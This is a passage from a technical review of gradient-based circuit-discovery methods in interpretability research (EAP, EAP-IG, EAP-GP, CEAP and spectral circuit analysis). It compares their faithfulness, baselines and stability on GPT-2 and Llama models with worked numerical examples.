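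EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and the clean-corrupted average would all miss some backup heads. If a backup head is inactive on the clean prompt because the main head is working, and inactive on the corrupted prompt because there is nothing to copy, its output is the same on both. The difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ is then zero, so these methods give its edges a score of zero, whatever the gradient is. The AutoCircuit variant could still detect the head, because it uses the head's output in each partly corrupted run.

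### The comparison on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits these methods find in GPT-2 small on the six tasks described earlier, including IOI and hypernymy. They measured how faithful the circuits were at a range of sizes.

EAP-IG (inputs) with five steps did about as well as EAP-IG (activations) across the tasks. The activation version used more than 20 times as much compute, by the count above, with no clear gain in faithfulness. Its scores may well be closer to those from exact patching, as they were for sparse features, but that is not necessarily an advantage when edges are redundant.

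EAP-IG (inputs) beat the AutoCircuit variant on every task except IOI. The variant tends to underrate edges on long routes, which could explain its weaker results, but Hanna and colleagues did not test that explanation, and it would not account for the IOI result.

The clean-corrupted average was the strongest competitor. It clearly improved on EAP, and EAP-IG (inputs) outperformed it only slightly, and only on subject-verb agreement. Two-step EAP-IG did worse than both the average and the five-step version. Since the two-step version and the average use the same number of gradients, where the gradients are taken must matter as well as how many there are.

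### Whether the middle of the path matters

These results weaken the argument for integrating along a full path. On these tasks, adding the gradient at the corrupted prompt seems to correct most of the error caused by saturation at the clean prompt. Edges with near-zero gradients at both prompts, like those of the head that switches tokens, would still need intermediate points, but they may be rare in these six tasks or matter little for the circuits.

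Research also suggests that computing the path integral more accurately has a limited effect on faithfulness. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which scores edges using the step-by-step sum described earlier and is as efficient as EAP-IG.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their patching effects, while EAP-IG may not. In the earlier one-edge example, an activation that moves as √α has a true effect of −1, but EAP-IG scores it −0.5. If a second branch has a true effect of −0.8 and its activation moves as α², EAP-IG scores it −1.13 and ranks it above the first branch.

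CEAP was tested on three tasks and four models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Its more accurate integration made the choice of edges more stable. When the search was repeated on different samples of prompts from the same dataset, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. But the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful to the model's behaviour.

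A full path has a clearer advantage when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean model. The gradient of this divergence is zero at the clean prompt, so averaging the clean and corrupted gradients ranks edges the same way as using the corrupted gradient alone. The average would miss edges that matter only in combination, such as the two in the AND example. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using intermediate blends, so it is the better choice for tasks with no clear list of right and wrong answers.

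The evidence for the clean-corrupted average is also limited. Hanna and colleagues repeated their main experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but compared only EAP and EAP-IG on those models. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes both the input and activation versions of EAP-IG, but not the average. Larger models or harder tasks might have more edges whose gradients are near zero at both prompts, which the average would miss.

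The saving is modest, at about 10 forward-pass equivalents per prompt pair. In the experiments on larger models, the slowest step was measuring the circuits' faithfulness, which both methods require.

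## Letting the model's gradient choose the path

EAP-IG moves along a straight line between the two prompts. As the AND example showed, another path with the same endpoints can divide the effect differently. Take the two edges that back each other up, with M = min(z₁ + z₂, 1), and start from the corrupted values, where z₁, z₂ and M are all 0. If z₁ rises to 1 first, it raises M from 0 to 1, and z₂ then adds nothing. The exact path integral gives these scores:

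| Path from corrupted to clean | Edge 1 | Edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ moves first | −1 | 0 |
| z₂ moves first | 0 | −1 |
| Straight line | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each pair of scores adds up to −1, the full effect, so completeness cannot settle which path is right.

EAP-IG uses a fixed difference instead of following each activation, so the order in which the edges move doesn't affect their scores here. Both edges have a gradient of 1 while z₁ + z₂ is below 1 and 0 afterwards. If the two moves take equally long, both gradients average 0.5 whichever edge moves first, so each edge scores −0.5. The path still affects this kind of score because it determines where the sampled points fall. If four of five points lie where the sum is below 1, both edges score −0.8, and if only one does, both score −0.2.

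The idea of fitting the path to the model comes from image attribution. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that the straight line from a black image to a photograph crosses regions with large gradients on irrelevant pixels, which adds noise to the attributions. Their method moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, such as the lowest 10%, towards their final values at each step. The path ends when every pixel matches the photograph, so the attributions satisfy completeness.

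### How EAP-GP works

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, brought a model-dependent path to edge scores. Their path, GradPath, is meant to avoid flat regions, whereas Guided IG avoids steep ones. Write γⱼ for the activation after j steps, x′ for its corrupted value, and G(γⱼ) for the model's output when the activation is γⱼ. The procedure is:

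1. Start at the clean activation, γ₀.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output at the corrupted value, Dⱼ = ‖G(γⱼ) − G(x′)‖².
3. Compute the gradient gⱼ of this distance with respect to γⱼ, divide it by its own length, and step in the opposite direction: γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path has k steps.
5. Average the metric's gradient at v's input over the k points after the start, and multiply by the sender's total change:

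score(u, v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/k) Σ ∇ᵥM(γⱼ), summed over j = 1, 2, …, k

6. Keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores, then remove any nodes left without incoming or outgoing edges.

Each step moves in the direction that, at the current point, brings the output towards its corrupted value fastest. The abstract of *EAP-GP* describes this direction as the difference between the gradients at the two inputs, but the formula takes the difference between two outputs and uses a backward pass to turn it into a direction for the activation.

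Zhang and colleagues write the path in terms of one edge's activation. Computing a separate path for each of GPT-2 small's 157 senders would take well over 100 times as long as EAP-IG, but they report that their method takes about five times as long, so they probably used one path for all the edges. The implementation in *CircuitKIT* uses a single path for all the edges, starting from the clean prompt's embeddings.

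With a shared path, five steps need 7 forward and 10 backward passes, equivalent to 27 forward passes, compared with 16 for EAP-IG. Part of the remaining gap in running time may arise because EAP-IG's blends are all known in advance and can run in a batch, while each point on GradPath depends on the one before.

### The case for avoiding flat regions

Zhang and colleagues argue that straight paths cross saturated regions, where gradients distort the edge scores, and that the path should avoid these regions.

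Their evidence for saturation on the straight path is a plot of one edge's gradient on IOI. The gradient is near zero over the first and last fifths of the path and varies only in between. The attention head that switches from one token to another has the same pattern. But one edge is not enough to establish how common this pattern is. If most important edges had near-zero gradients at both ends, averaging the clean and corrupted gradients would work badly, yet Hanna and colleagues found it almost as good as EAP-IG on these six tasks.

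Flat regions do not make an exact integral less accurate, so the claim that they distort scores needs more explanation. With M = min(2z, 1), the metric is constant over half of the path, so that half should add nothing to the integral, and the edge still gets the correct score of −1.

Flat regions can make an edge's score wrong if there are too few samples. Suppose the metric is 0 until z reaches 0.45, rises to 1 by z = 0.55, and stays there. EAP-IG's five points, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, all miss the slope, so the edge scores 0 instead of −1. With 20 midpoints, two land on the slope, where the gradient is 10, so the average gradient is 1 and the score is correct. Taking more samples therefore fixes the error without changing the path. But Hanna and colleagues found that circuits on IOI were about equally faithful with anywhere from three to 50 steps, so undersampling is unlikely to explain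 why EAP-IG does worse than EAP-GP there.

The fixed difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ is another source of error. In the earlier example where the activation follows √α, three quarters of the path lies in the flat region, so EAP-IG gives −0.5 instead of −1. CEAP, developed by Wu and colleagues, corrects this error, whereas EAP-GP changes the path but keeps the fixed difference.

Avoiding flat regions while keeping the fixed difference can make the scores worse. Suppose edge A's effect on the metric is min(2z, 1) and edge B's is 1.5z, with z going from 1 to 0 for both. Their true scores are −1 and −1.5. If every sampled point lies in A's sloped half, A's average gradient is 2 and its score is −2, while B's is still −1.5. A then ranks above B, although corrupting B does more damage. Sampling evenly over the whole range would include the zero gradients from A's flat half and bring its score back to −1.

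How well GradPath avoids flat regions is also uncertain. It follows the steepest change in the model's output, but a shared path that is steep for the output as a whole can still be flat for a particular edge. It also starts at the clean prompt, where saturation caused EAP's errors. If the output responds only weakly there, the gradient of the distance is small too. Dividing the gradient by its length still produces a full-sized step, but tiny gradients then determine the direction. If M = min(2z, 1) were the model's only output, the gradient at the clean value would be exactly zero and the first step would be undefined. GPT-2's output has 50,257 logits, which makes an exact zero unlikely.

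### Whether the path reaches the corrupted value

Zhang and colleagues define GradPath as ending at the corrupted activation, but the update rule does not ensure this. Dividing a gradient by its length gives a vector of length 1, so five steps cover a distance of at most 5. The path stops at least 7 short if the clean and corrupted activations are 12 apart, and overshoots on the first step if they are 0.5 apart.

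The path can also reach the right output at the wrong activation. Suppose the output is a + b, with (a, b) equal to (3, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted one. The output depends on a and b equally, so each step changes both by 0.71:

| Step | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.29 | −0.71 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.59 | −1.41 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.88 | −2.12 | −1.24 |
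| 4 | 1.59 | −1.41 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.88 | −2.12 | −1.24 |

The output comes within 0.17 of its corrupted value, but (a, b) stays at least about 2.1 from (0, 0), and after two steps the path alternates between two points. The path also changes b, which is the same on both prompts. In the IOI example, a gradient step can move the embedding of every token, while the straight line moves only the embedding of the one name that differs. Some of the gradients may therefore be computed at inputs that differ from both prompts in irrelevant ways.

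An exact integral along such a path would equal the change in the metric between the clean prompt and the point where the path stops, rather than the change between the two prompts. Guided IG avoids this problem because it only moves pixel values towards their final values.

EAP-GP could still find better circuits. EAP-IG's circuits were sometimes more faithful than those built from exact patching scores, so a score can be useful for choosing edges without being an accurate estimate. But the theory does not show that EAP-GP's scores are more accurate, so the case for it depends on its results.

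### Results on three GPT-2 models

Zhang and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP on the six tasks from Hanna and colleagues, using five steps for the last two methods. Their main results are for GPT-2 small at 97.5% sparsity, which leaves about 812 edges in the circuit:

| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
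| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The improvement on IOI is large. The improvement on Greater-Than is doubtful, because EAP-IG scores higher (99.5% to 99.0%) in the paper's more detailed results for the same task and sparsity. Both methods score so close to 100% that the task can hardly distinguish them.

The detailed results also cover GPT-2 medium, with 231,877 edges, and GPT-2 XL, with 2,235,025. The last three columns give EAP-GP's lead over EAP-IG in percentage points, at a sparsity of about 97.5% for each model:

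| Task | EAP-IG, small | EAP-GP, small | Lead, small | Lead, medium | Lead, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 62.5% | 80.1% | +17.6 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 84.6% | 96.1% | +11.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gender-Bias | 91.0% | 91.1% | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Capital-Country | 91.6% | 93.7% | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Hypernymy | 55.6% | 67.2% | +11.6 | +9.7 | +4.9 |
| Greater-Than | 99.5% | 99.0% | −0.5 | +3.9 | +0.5 |

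EAP-GP is clearly ahead on hypernymy in all three models, but its large leads on IOI and subject-verb agreement mostly disappear in the larger models. This may be partly because the same sparsity leaves far more edges in a larger model (about 54,000 in GPT-2 XL), so EAP-IG's circuits are already close to the full model on several tasks.

Even on GPT-2 small, which method leads on IOI depends on the size of the circuit. With about 617 edges, EAP-IG scores 65.1% and EAP-GP 65.2%. With about 325, EAP-IG is slightly ahead, at 42.5% to 41.1%. EAP-GP's 17.6-point lead appears only at the largest size in the detailed results, where EAP-IG's score falls as edges are added and EAP-GP's keeps rising. EAP-GP's advantage is more consistent on subject-verb agreement, where it leads at every size listed, by as much as 23 points.

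Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the circuits overlap with those researchers had found by hand. On Greater-Than, EAP-GP recovered the known nodes and edges more accurately than the other two methods. On IOI, it was worse at first and became slightly better only after recovering about 80% of the known nodes, or a quarter of the known edges.

### More steps and missing comparisons

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps from 3 to 20 on IOI and Gender-Bias. Four or five steps were enough to find faithful circuits, and more than five sometimes made the circuits less faithful. They suggest that ranking by absolute score lets in edges that hurt performance, and that gradients become unstable near the corrupted input. They attribute the instability to the gradient shrinking there, since dividing by its length then enlarges the steps.

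The division actually keeps every step at length 1, but fixed-length steps can still cause the instability they describe. In the a + b example, the path overshoots and then alternates. Adding steps to a straight path places more points between the same two ends, but adding steps to GradPath makes the path longer, so k controls both its length and the number of gradients averaged. EAP-IG's results were stable with three or more steps, whereas EAP-GP users have to choose k more carefully.

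The most important missing comparison is with the average of the clean and corrupted gradients, which had already come close to EAP-IG with much less compute. Zhang and colleagues say that EAP-GP with two steps uses this average, but they tested only three or more steps. Their formula also does not reduce to this average, because with k = 2 it uses the gradients one and two steps away from the clean prompt. They say that one step gives EAP, but the formula then takes the gradient one step away from the clean prompt rather than at the prompt itself.

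A comparison with the clean-corrupted average would help explain EAP-GP's gains. EAP-IG's five points include the clean prompt, while EAP-GP's start one step away from it and move quickly towards the corrupted output. EAP-GP therefore gives less weight to gradients near the clean prompt, where EAP has the most trouble. This average also shifts weight away from the clean prompt, as would a straight path sampled at midpoints or left endpoints. If either matched EAP-GP, the gains would come from the choice of points, and the adaptive path would be unnecessary.

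### Later tests

Two later papers tested EAP-GP with their own implementations, and neither reproduced its advantage on IOI. *CircuitKIT* scored whole heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small instead of edges. Circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP all recovered 100% of the IOI behaviour when corrupted activations replaced everything outside the circuit. With zeros instead of corrupted activations, recovery fell to 88% for EAP, 70% for EAP-IG and 22% for EAP-GP. EAP-GP's top components still included 10 of the 15 heads in the circuit found by hand, compared with nine for each of the other methods.

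EAP-GP did better when the aim was to shrink a model. The same paper reports an experiment that removed the 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that each method scored as least important, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 92.7% of its original accuracy with EAP-GP's scores, 86.6% with EAP's and 57.1% with EAP-IG's. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and it measured which parts a model can do without, not whether a circuit is faithful.

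*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested edges, which is closer to the original experiment. It compared two further-trained versions of GPT-2 small, one trained to resist small disturbances to its embeddings. It measured the area under the faithfulness curve with circuit size on a logarithmic scale, where the maximum area is about 10.4. On IOI, EAP-IG's areas were 0.87 and 0.60 for the two models, while EAP-GP's were −0.97 and −0.70. A negative area means many of the circuits did worse than the fully corrupted run. EAP-IG's areas were also larger on Greater-Than, by 0.10 and 0.56.

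EAP-IG still did better when Elimadi used a selection rule that keeps the circuit connected, so disconnected circuits did not explain the result. But Elimadi had no public reference code to work from and assumed a single path shared by all edges. Elimadi could not rule out a bug and draws no conclusion about EAP-GP in general.

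## How the baseline and the variant change the circuit found

An edge score depends on the baseline, the signal that replaces the clean one. In most of the work described so far, the baseline came from the corrupted prompt. For example, suppose the metric is M = min(2z, 1) and the clean value of z is 1. Replacing z with 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0, replacing it with 0.25 lowers it to 0.5, and replacing it with 0.5 leaves it at 1. The true scores for these baselines are therefore −1, −0.5 and 0.

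EAP-IG with many steps gives all three scores correctly, whereas EAP gives 0 each time. In EAP, the baseline affects only the difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ, because the gradient always comes from the clean prompt. In EAP-IG, the baseline also affects the path along which the gradients are averaged, and therefore their average.

### What each baseline holds constant

A matched corrupted prompt keeps everything the same except one detail, so only edges that respond to this detail can have a nonzero score.

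A dataset mean replaces a node's output with its average over many prompts. This keeps what the prompts have in common, such as their template, and removes what distinguishes them. In IOI, the names and places differ between prompts, so an edge can score highly for carrying a name even if it has no role in detecting that a name is repeated. A positional mean uses a separate average for each token position, so it also preserves the node's typical output there. Positional means make sense only if the prompts share a layout.

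Noised embeddings are the clean prompt's embeddings plus random numbers. Weak noise preserves most of the prompt's meaning and strong noise destroys it, but neither isolates a particular detail. A zero baseline removes a node's whole output, including any part that would be the same on every text, so later components may receive inputs unlike any that occurred in training.

The choice matters even when the model is linear. In the earlier example with two senders, the gradient at v was (0.5, −0.2). Sender u output (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, while w output (2, 1) and (2, 0). The edge scores are:

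| Baseline | Edge from u | Edge from w |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Mean of the two prompts | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| Zeros | −0.50 | −0.80 |

The mean baseline halves the scores of both senders, u and w, and keeps their order. The zero baseline ranks w above u and changes the sign of w's score, because w supplies 2 units of the helpful component on both prompts and only the zero baseline removes them.

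### Designing the matched pair

*Beyond Patching* warns that if a matched pair differs in anything besides the intended change, the activation difference also reflects incidental differences in wording. Templates make close matching easy for IOI and Greater-Than, but it is much harder for natural text or for behaviours that take several steps.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) designed such a pair for a less standard behaviour. They wanted to know why language models report high confidence in wrong answers. The model answers a factual question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 99. The clean prompt contains the model's own wrong answer, and the corrupted prompt contains the right one. They avoided random or meaningless tokens because the model might react to their strangeness, which would add activation differences unrelated to confidence.

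Inserting the right answer lowered the model's preference for high ratings on some questions and raised it on others. Many of the scores would have cancelled out if averaged over all the questions, so the search for the circuit used only those where the preference fell sharply. Control experiments with other substituted answers showed that the circuit still responds to the answer in the prompt largely regardless of whether it is right, so the pair did not isolate correctness.

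### Activation times gradient

Some recent papers define EAP without a difference, as the edge's activation times the gradient:

zᵤ · ∇ᵥM

Setting z′ᵤ to zero in the usual EAP formula gives −zᵤ · ∇ᵥM, so this is EAP with a zero baseline and the sign reversed. In the example above, it would rank w's edge first.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes EAP in this way and states that it takes one forward and one backward pass. That is correct for a zero baseline, which needs no corrupted run, but Syed and colleagues' method takes two forward passes.

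The same EAP formula appears in appendices to the overconfidence study and to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses circuits to decide which weights to change when updating a fact in a model. Both appendices cite Nanda's post, which multiplies the gradient by a difference. However, both studies report running EAP-IG, and their formulas for it use the difference between clean and corrupted activations. Their circuits therefore depend on matched prompts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, for example, pairs a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with the same question about Lionel Messi's. A reader who implemented the printed EAP formula would be using a different baseline.

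### Variation between prompts

Scores also vary from one prompt pair to the next, even when the kind of baseline stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation and its effect on circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. They used four estimators, which were EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG and the clean-corrupted average.

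For GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching score across prompts was often close to half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

EAP's scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact scores, but their means were proportionally even smaller, so the scores varied more relative to their means. Saturation could produce this pattern. Suppose an edge's exact scores on three prompts are −0.4, −1 and −1.6, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.49. If the metric is flat at the last two clean prompts, EAP might give −0.3, 0 and 0. The mean is then −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.14, or 1.4 times the size of the mean.

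Some of this variation is real, because an edge can matter more on some prompts than on others. Averaging also reduces its effect on the scores. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. That is precise enough to distinguish a score of −1 from one of −0.1, but not −0.10 from −0.09. Edges near the cut-off are therefore the most likely to enter or leave a circuit.

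Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change by running EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts.

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26 = 0.54. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

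The first two columns of numbers give their averages over models and tasks. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, so the last two columns exclude that task from every row.

| Change to the data | Overlap | Error | Overlap without agreement task | Error without agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
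| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Leaving out subject-verb agreement lowers the bootstrap figure and removes most of the difference in error between new datasets and paraphrases.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But sampling noise alone does not easily explain why the bootstrap gave less stable circuits than new datasets did, because drawing n prompts with replacement should change an average score about as much as drawing n new ones. The errors also differ greatly, with circuits in Llama-3.2-1B on IOI averaging 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. The two experiments may therefore have differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets or the kind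 of prompts.

The bootstrap results still call for caution about circuits found from a single dataset. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, to be called stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task for which they report bootstrap figures, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold. Its overlap is 1, and the circuit they list for it has a single edge.

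### Circuits from different variants

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the method. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Overlap is measured against the median circuit for each task, which has 28 edges for Greater-Than and 6 for IOI. The brackets give the number of shared edges, calculated from the overlap and the sizes of the two circuits.

| Estimator and baseline | Greater-Than error | Edges | Overlap (shared) | IOI error | Edges | Overlap (shared) |
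|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 23 | 0.42 (15) | 0.69 | 3 | 0.29 (2) |
| Clean-corrupted average, corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 0.42 (13) | 0.69 | 9 | 0.07 (1) |
| EAP-IG (activations), corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 17 | 0.10 (4) | 0.69 | 12 | 0.13 (2) |
| EAP-IG (inputs), corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 0.57 (16) | 0.69 | 7 | 0.18 (2) |
| EAP-IG (inputs), corrupted prompt, median score | 0.20 | 10 | 0.09 (3) | 0.69 | 6 | 1.00 (6) |
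| EAP-IG (inputs), dataset mean | 0.19 | 28 | 1.00 (28) | 0.72 | 7 | 0.18 (2) |
| EAP-IG (inputs), positional mean | 0.41 | 33 | 0.30 (14) | 0.82 | 6 | 1.00 (6) |

Within each task, the five circuits that use the corrupted prompt have the same error to two decimal places, but they often share few edges with the median circuit. Taking the median of the scores instead of their sum is enough to change most of the circuit. The overlaps are higher on subject-verb agreement, between 0.53 and 1.

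Low overlap can also come from a difference in size. For IOI in the base Llama model, the clean-corrupted average gives a circuit of 448 edges that includes all seven edges of the median circuit, yet the overlap between the two is only 0.016.

EAP-IG (activations) selects mostly different edges, which circuit size does not explain. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuit has five edges, and only one of them is among the 20 in the median circuit. For Greater-Than in the table, 13 of its 17 edges are missing from a circuit of 28 edges. Hanna and colleagues found the two versions of EAP-IG about equally faithful on GPT-2 small, so methods with similar faithfulness may select different edges.

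Replacing the corrupted prompt with the dataset mean had much less effect. Méloux and colleagues report both baselines for EAP-IG (inputs) on seven combinations of model and task. In six, the two circuits are identical or one contains the other. In the table, for instance, all 16 Greater-Than edges found with the corrupted prompt are among the 28 found with the mean. We can't tell from the published figures whether this also holds for the seventh, IOI in the instruction-tuned model.

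Cutting a single ranking at two different points would give nested circuits, so the two baselines may rank the top edges almost identically. In the example with two senders, the mean also changed the size of the scores but not their order. The positional mean changed the circuits more often. The study includes a zero baseline only for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where it gave the same single edge, so the study provides little evidence of how zeros change a circuit.

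The baseline can also affect the test of a circuit. Two of the IOI circuits in the table have the same six edges, but one has an error of 0.69 and the other 0.82. This is probably because the test replaced the signals outside the circuit with corrupted activations in one case and positional means in the other.

### How strong the corruption is

Researchers who use noised embeddings must also choose how much noise to add. Méloux and colleagues tried nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small. The set of important edges changed as the noise grew, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

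The saturated edge suggests why scores could be least predictable at an intermediate amount of noise. With M = min(2z, 1), weak noise might leave z near 1, where the score is 0 on every draw. Very strong noise might usually push z to 0 or below, where the metric has clearly fallen. With intermediate noise, one draw might take z to 0.6, for a score of 0, and the next to 0.25, for a score of −0.5. Méloux and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they advise repeating the search at several noise levels, which would show whether an edge matters only within a narrow range.

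### Whether tiny circuits make the problem look worse

These circuits are very small. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small have at most 21 edges, under 0.07% of the total, while Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. Many of the small circuits also reproduce the model poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits disagree with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and the subject-verb agreement circuits on at least 73%. When circuits don't explain the behaviour, differences between them are weak evidence about whether better circuits would also differ.

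The matching errors in the table support this objection. The five IOI circuits found with corrupted prompts have between 3 and 12 edges, yet they all have the same error and, to two digits, the same KL divergence from the full model. We would expect this if none of them moved the output far from that of the fully corrupted run. Even a low error may not show that a circuit is complete. The one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small has an error of 0.06, but a single edge can hardly be the whole mechanism, so the metric may be too easy to satisfy on that task.

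Better circuits can be unstable too. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where the error was about 0.11, bootstrap circuits had an average overlap of 0.67, which is higher than the 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models but still below the proposed minimum. EAP's 12-edge circuit also shared only nine edges with the 20-edge circuit from EAP-IG (inputs).

Larger circuits may be more stable. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges for IOI on GPT-2 small, the lists of the top 1% of edges differed by only about 4% between subsets of the data. If the lists were equally long, their overlap was about 0.92.

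The small circuits also draw on a limited set of edges. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the data, estimator, baseline and selection settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges, or 1.4%, appeared in any circuit. The most common edge, from MLP 10 to the output, was in 92% of the circuits, but about half of the 464 were in fewer than 10%. Their overlap measure counts every edge equally, and they acknowledge that it could miss a stable core of edges when the other edges vary. The evidence therefore gives more reason to doubt exactly which edges belong in a very small circuit than to doubt the broad region of the model that EAP and its variants identify.

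### Coarser and finer units

The choice of unit also affects how stable a circuit appears. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. The researchers kept the top 10% of units for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of its prompts.

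Consistency in this study is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. With EAP-IG, the median across models and tasks was 88.6% for components but only 3.9% for neurons. The study did not include edges, but a graph has far more edges than components, so edge circuits could plausibly share some of the instability of neuron circuits.

Another weakness of the consistent circuits was that they were not specific to a task. For components, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

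Matched prompts don't fully prevent this. They cancel whatever a component does in the same way on both prompts, but not general processing applied to the detail that differs. If an early MLP processes every name, changing a name changes its output, whatever the task. This fits the results for Llama-3.2-3B, where 14 of the 17 components common to all six task circuits were MLPs.

The researchers also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. A claim that two tasks share a mechanism because their circuits overlap needs a comparison with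 unrelated tasks, using the same method.

### Finding circuits without corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* proposes avoiding the choice of baseline by scoring without corrupted prompts. It argues that matched pairs are laborious to write, must be redesigned for every task, and tie the circuit to details of the prompt design. Its alternative, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), looks for what the gradients have in common across different wordings of the same prompt.

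SCA computes gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. The procedure is:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts.
2. Compute the gradient of a task loss for every paraphrase, and average over the five versions of each prompt.
3. Group the attention heads in each layer into one block and the MLP weight matrices into another.
4. Within each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size across the 100 prompts.
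5. Score each head or matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times a measure of how well the block's gradients agree across prompts.

SCA averages over paraphrases to try to cancel the effects of wording and leave those of the task. Its scores have no difference term, so they do not estimate how much a particular replacement would change the metric. SCA also uses gradients only at ordinary prompts. If the metric is M = min(2z, 1) and z > 1/2, the gradient with respect to any weight that affects M only through z is also zero, so SCA should be as vulnerable to saturation as EAP.

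The researchers compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL divergence at the level of nodes. They ranked attention heads by the sum of the absolute scores of their edges, then measured how much of the effect of patching all the heads came from patching only the highest-ranked ones. On GPT-2 small, SCA did about as well as the EAP methods on most of 12 tasks, and it did better among the first ten heads on four of them. On three others, it needed roughly 20 to 40 heads to account for 80% of the effect, compared with 5 to 15 for the EAP-IG methods.

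On IOI, all the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG belonged to the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. Over the whole ranking, however, SCA had an average precision of 0.694, against 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.18. SCA ranked the name movers higher than EAP-IG did, but it missed many of the heads that detect the repeated name. The standard IOI corruption removes that repetition, so comparing the original and corrupted prompts, which SCA does not do, may help EAP find those heads.

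SCA also still needs careful prompt design. Its loss contrasts right answers with wrong ones, and the researchers used corrupted prompts to evaluate its rankings. They had a language model draft the paraphrase templates, then checked them by hand and with scripts to make sure no wording gave away the answer. On Pythia-160M, the other model they tested, SCA did worse than the EAP methods on tasks about gender and professions. Because SCA ranks heads and weight matrices, it cannot replace EAP for finding which connections between them carry the behaviour.

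## How faithful the resulting circuits are

To find out which of two methods' circuits works, researchers have to run each circuit and measure its faithfulness, because comparing the selected edges does not show this. Hanna and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024, and most later comparisons of EAP and EAP-IG start from it.

### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

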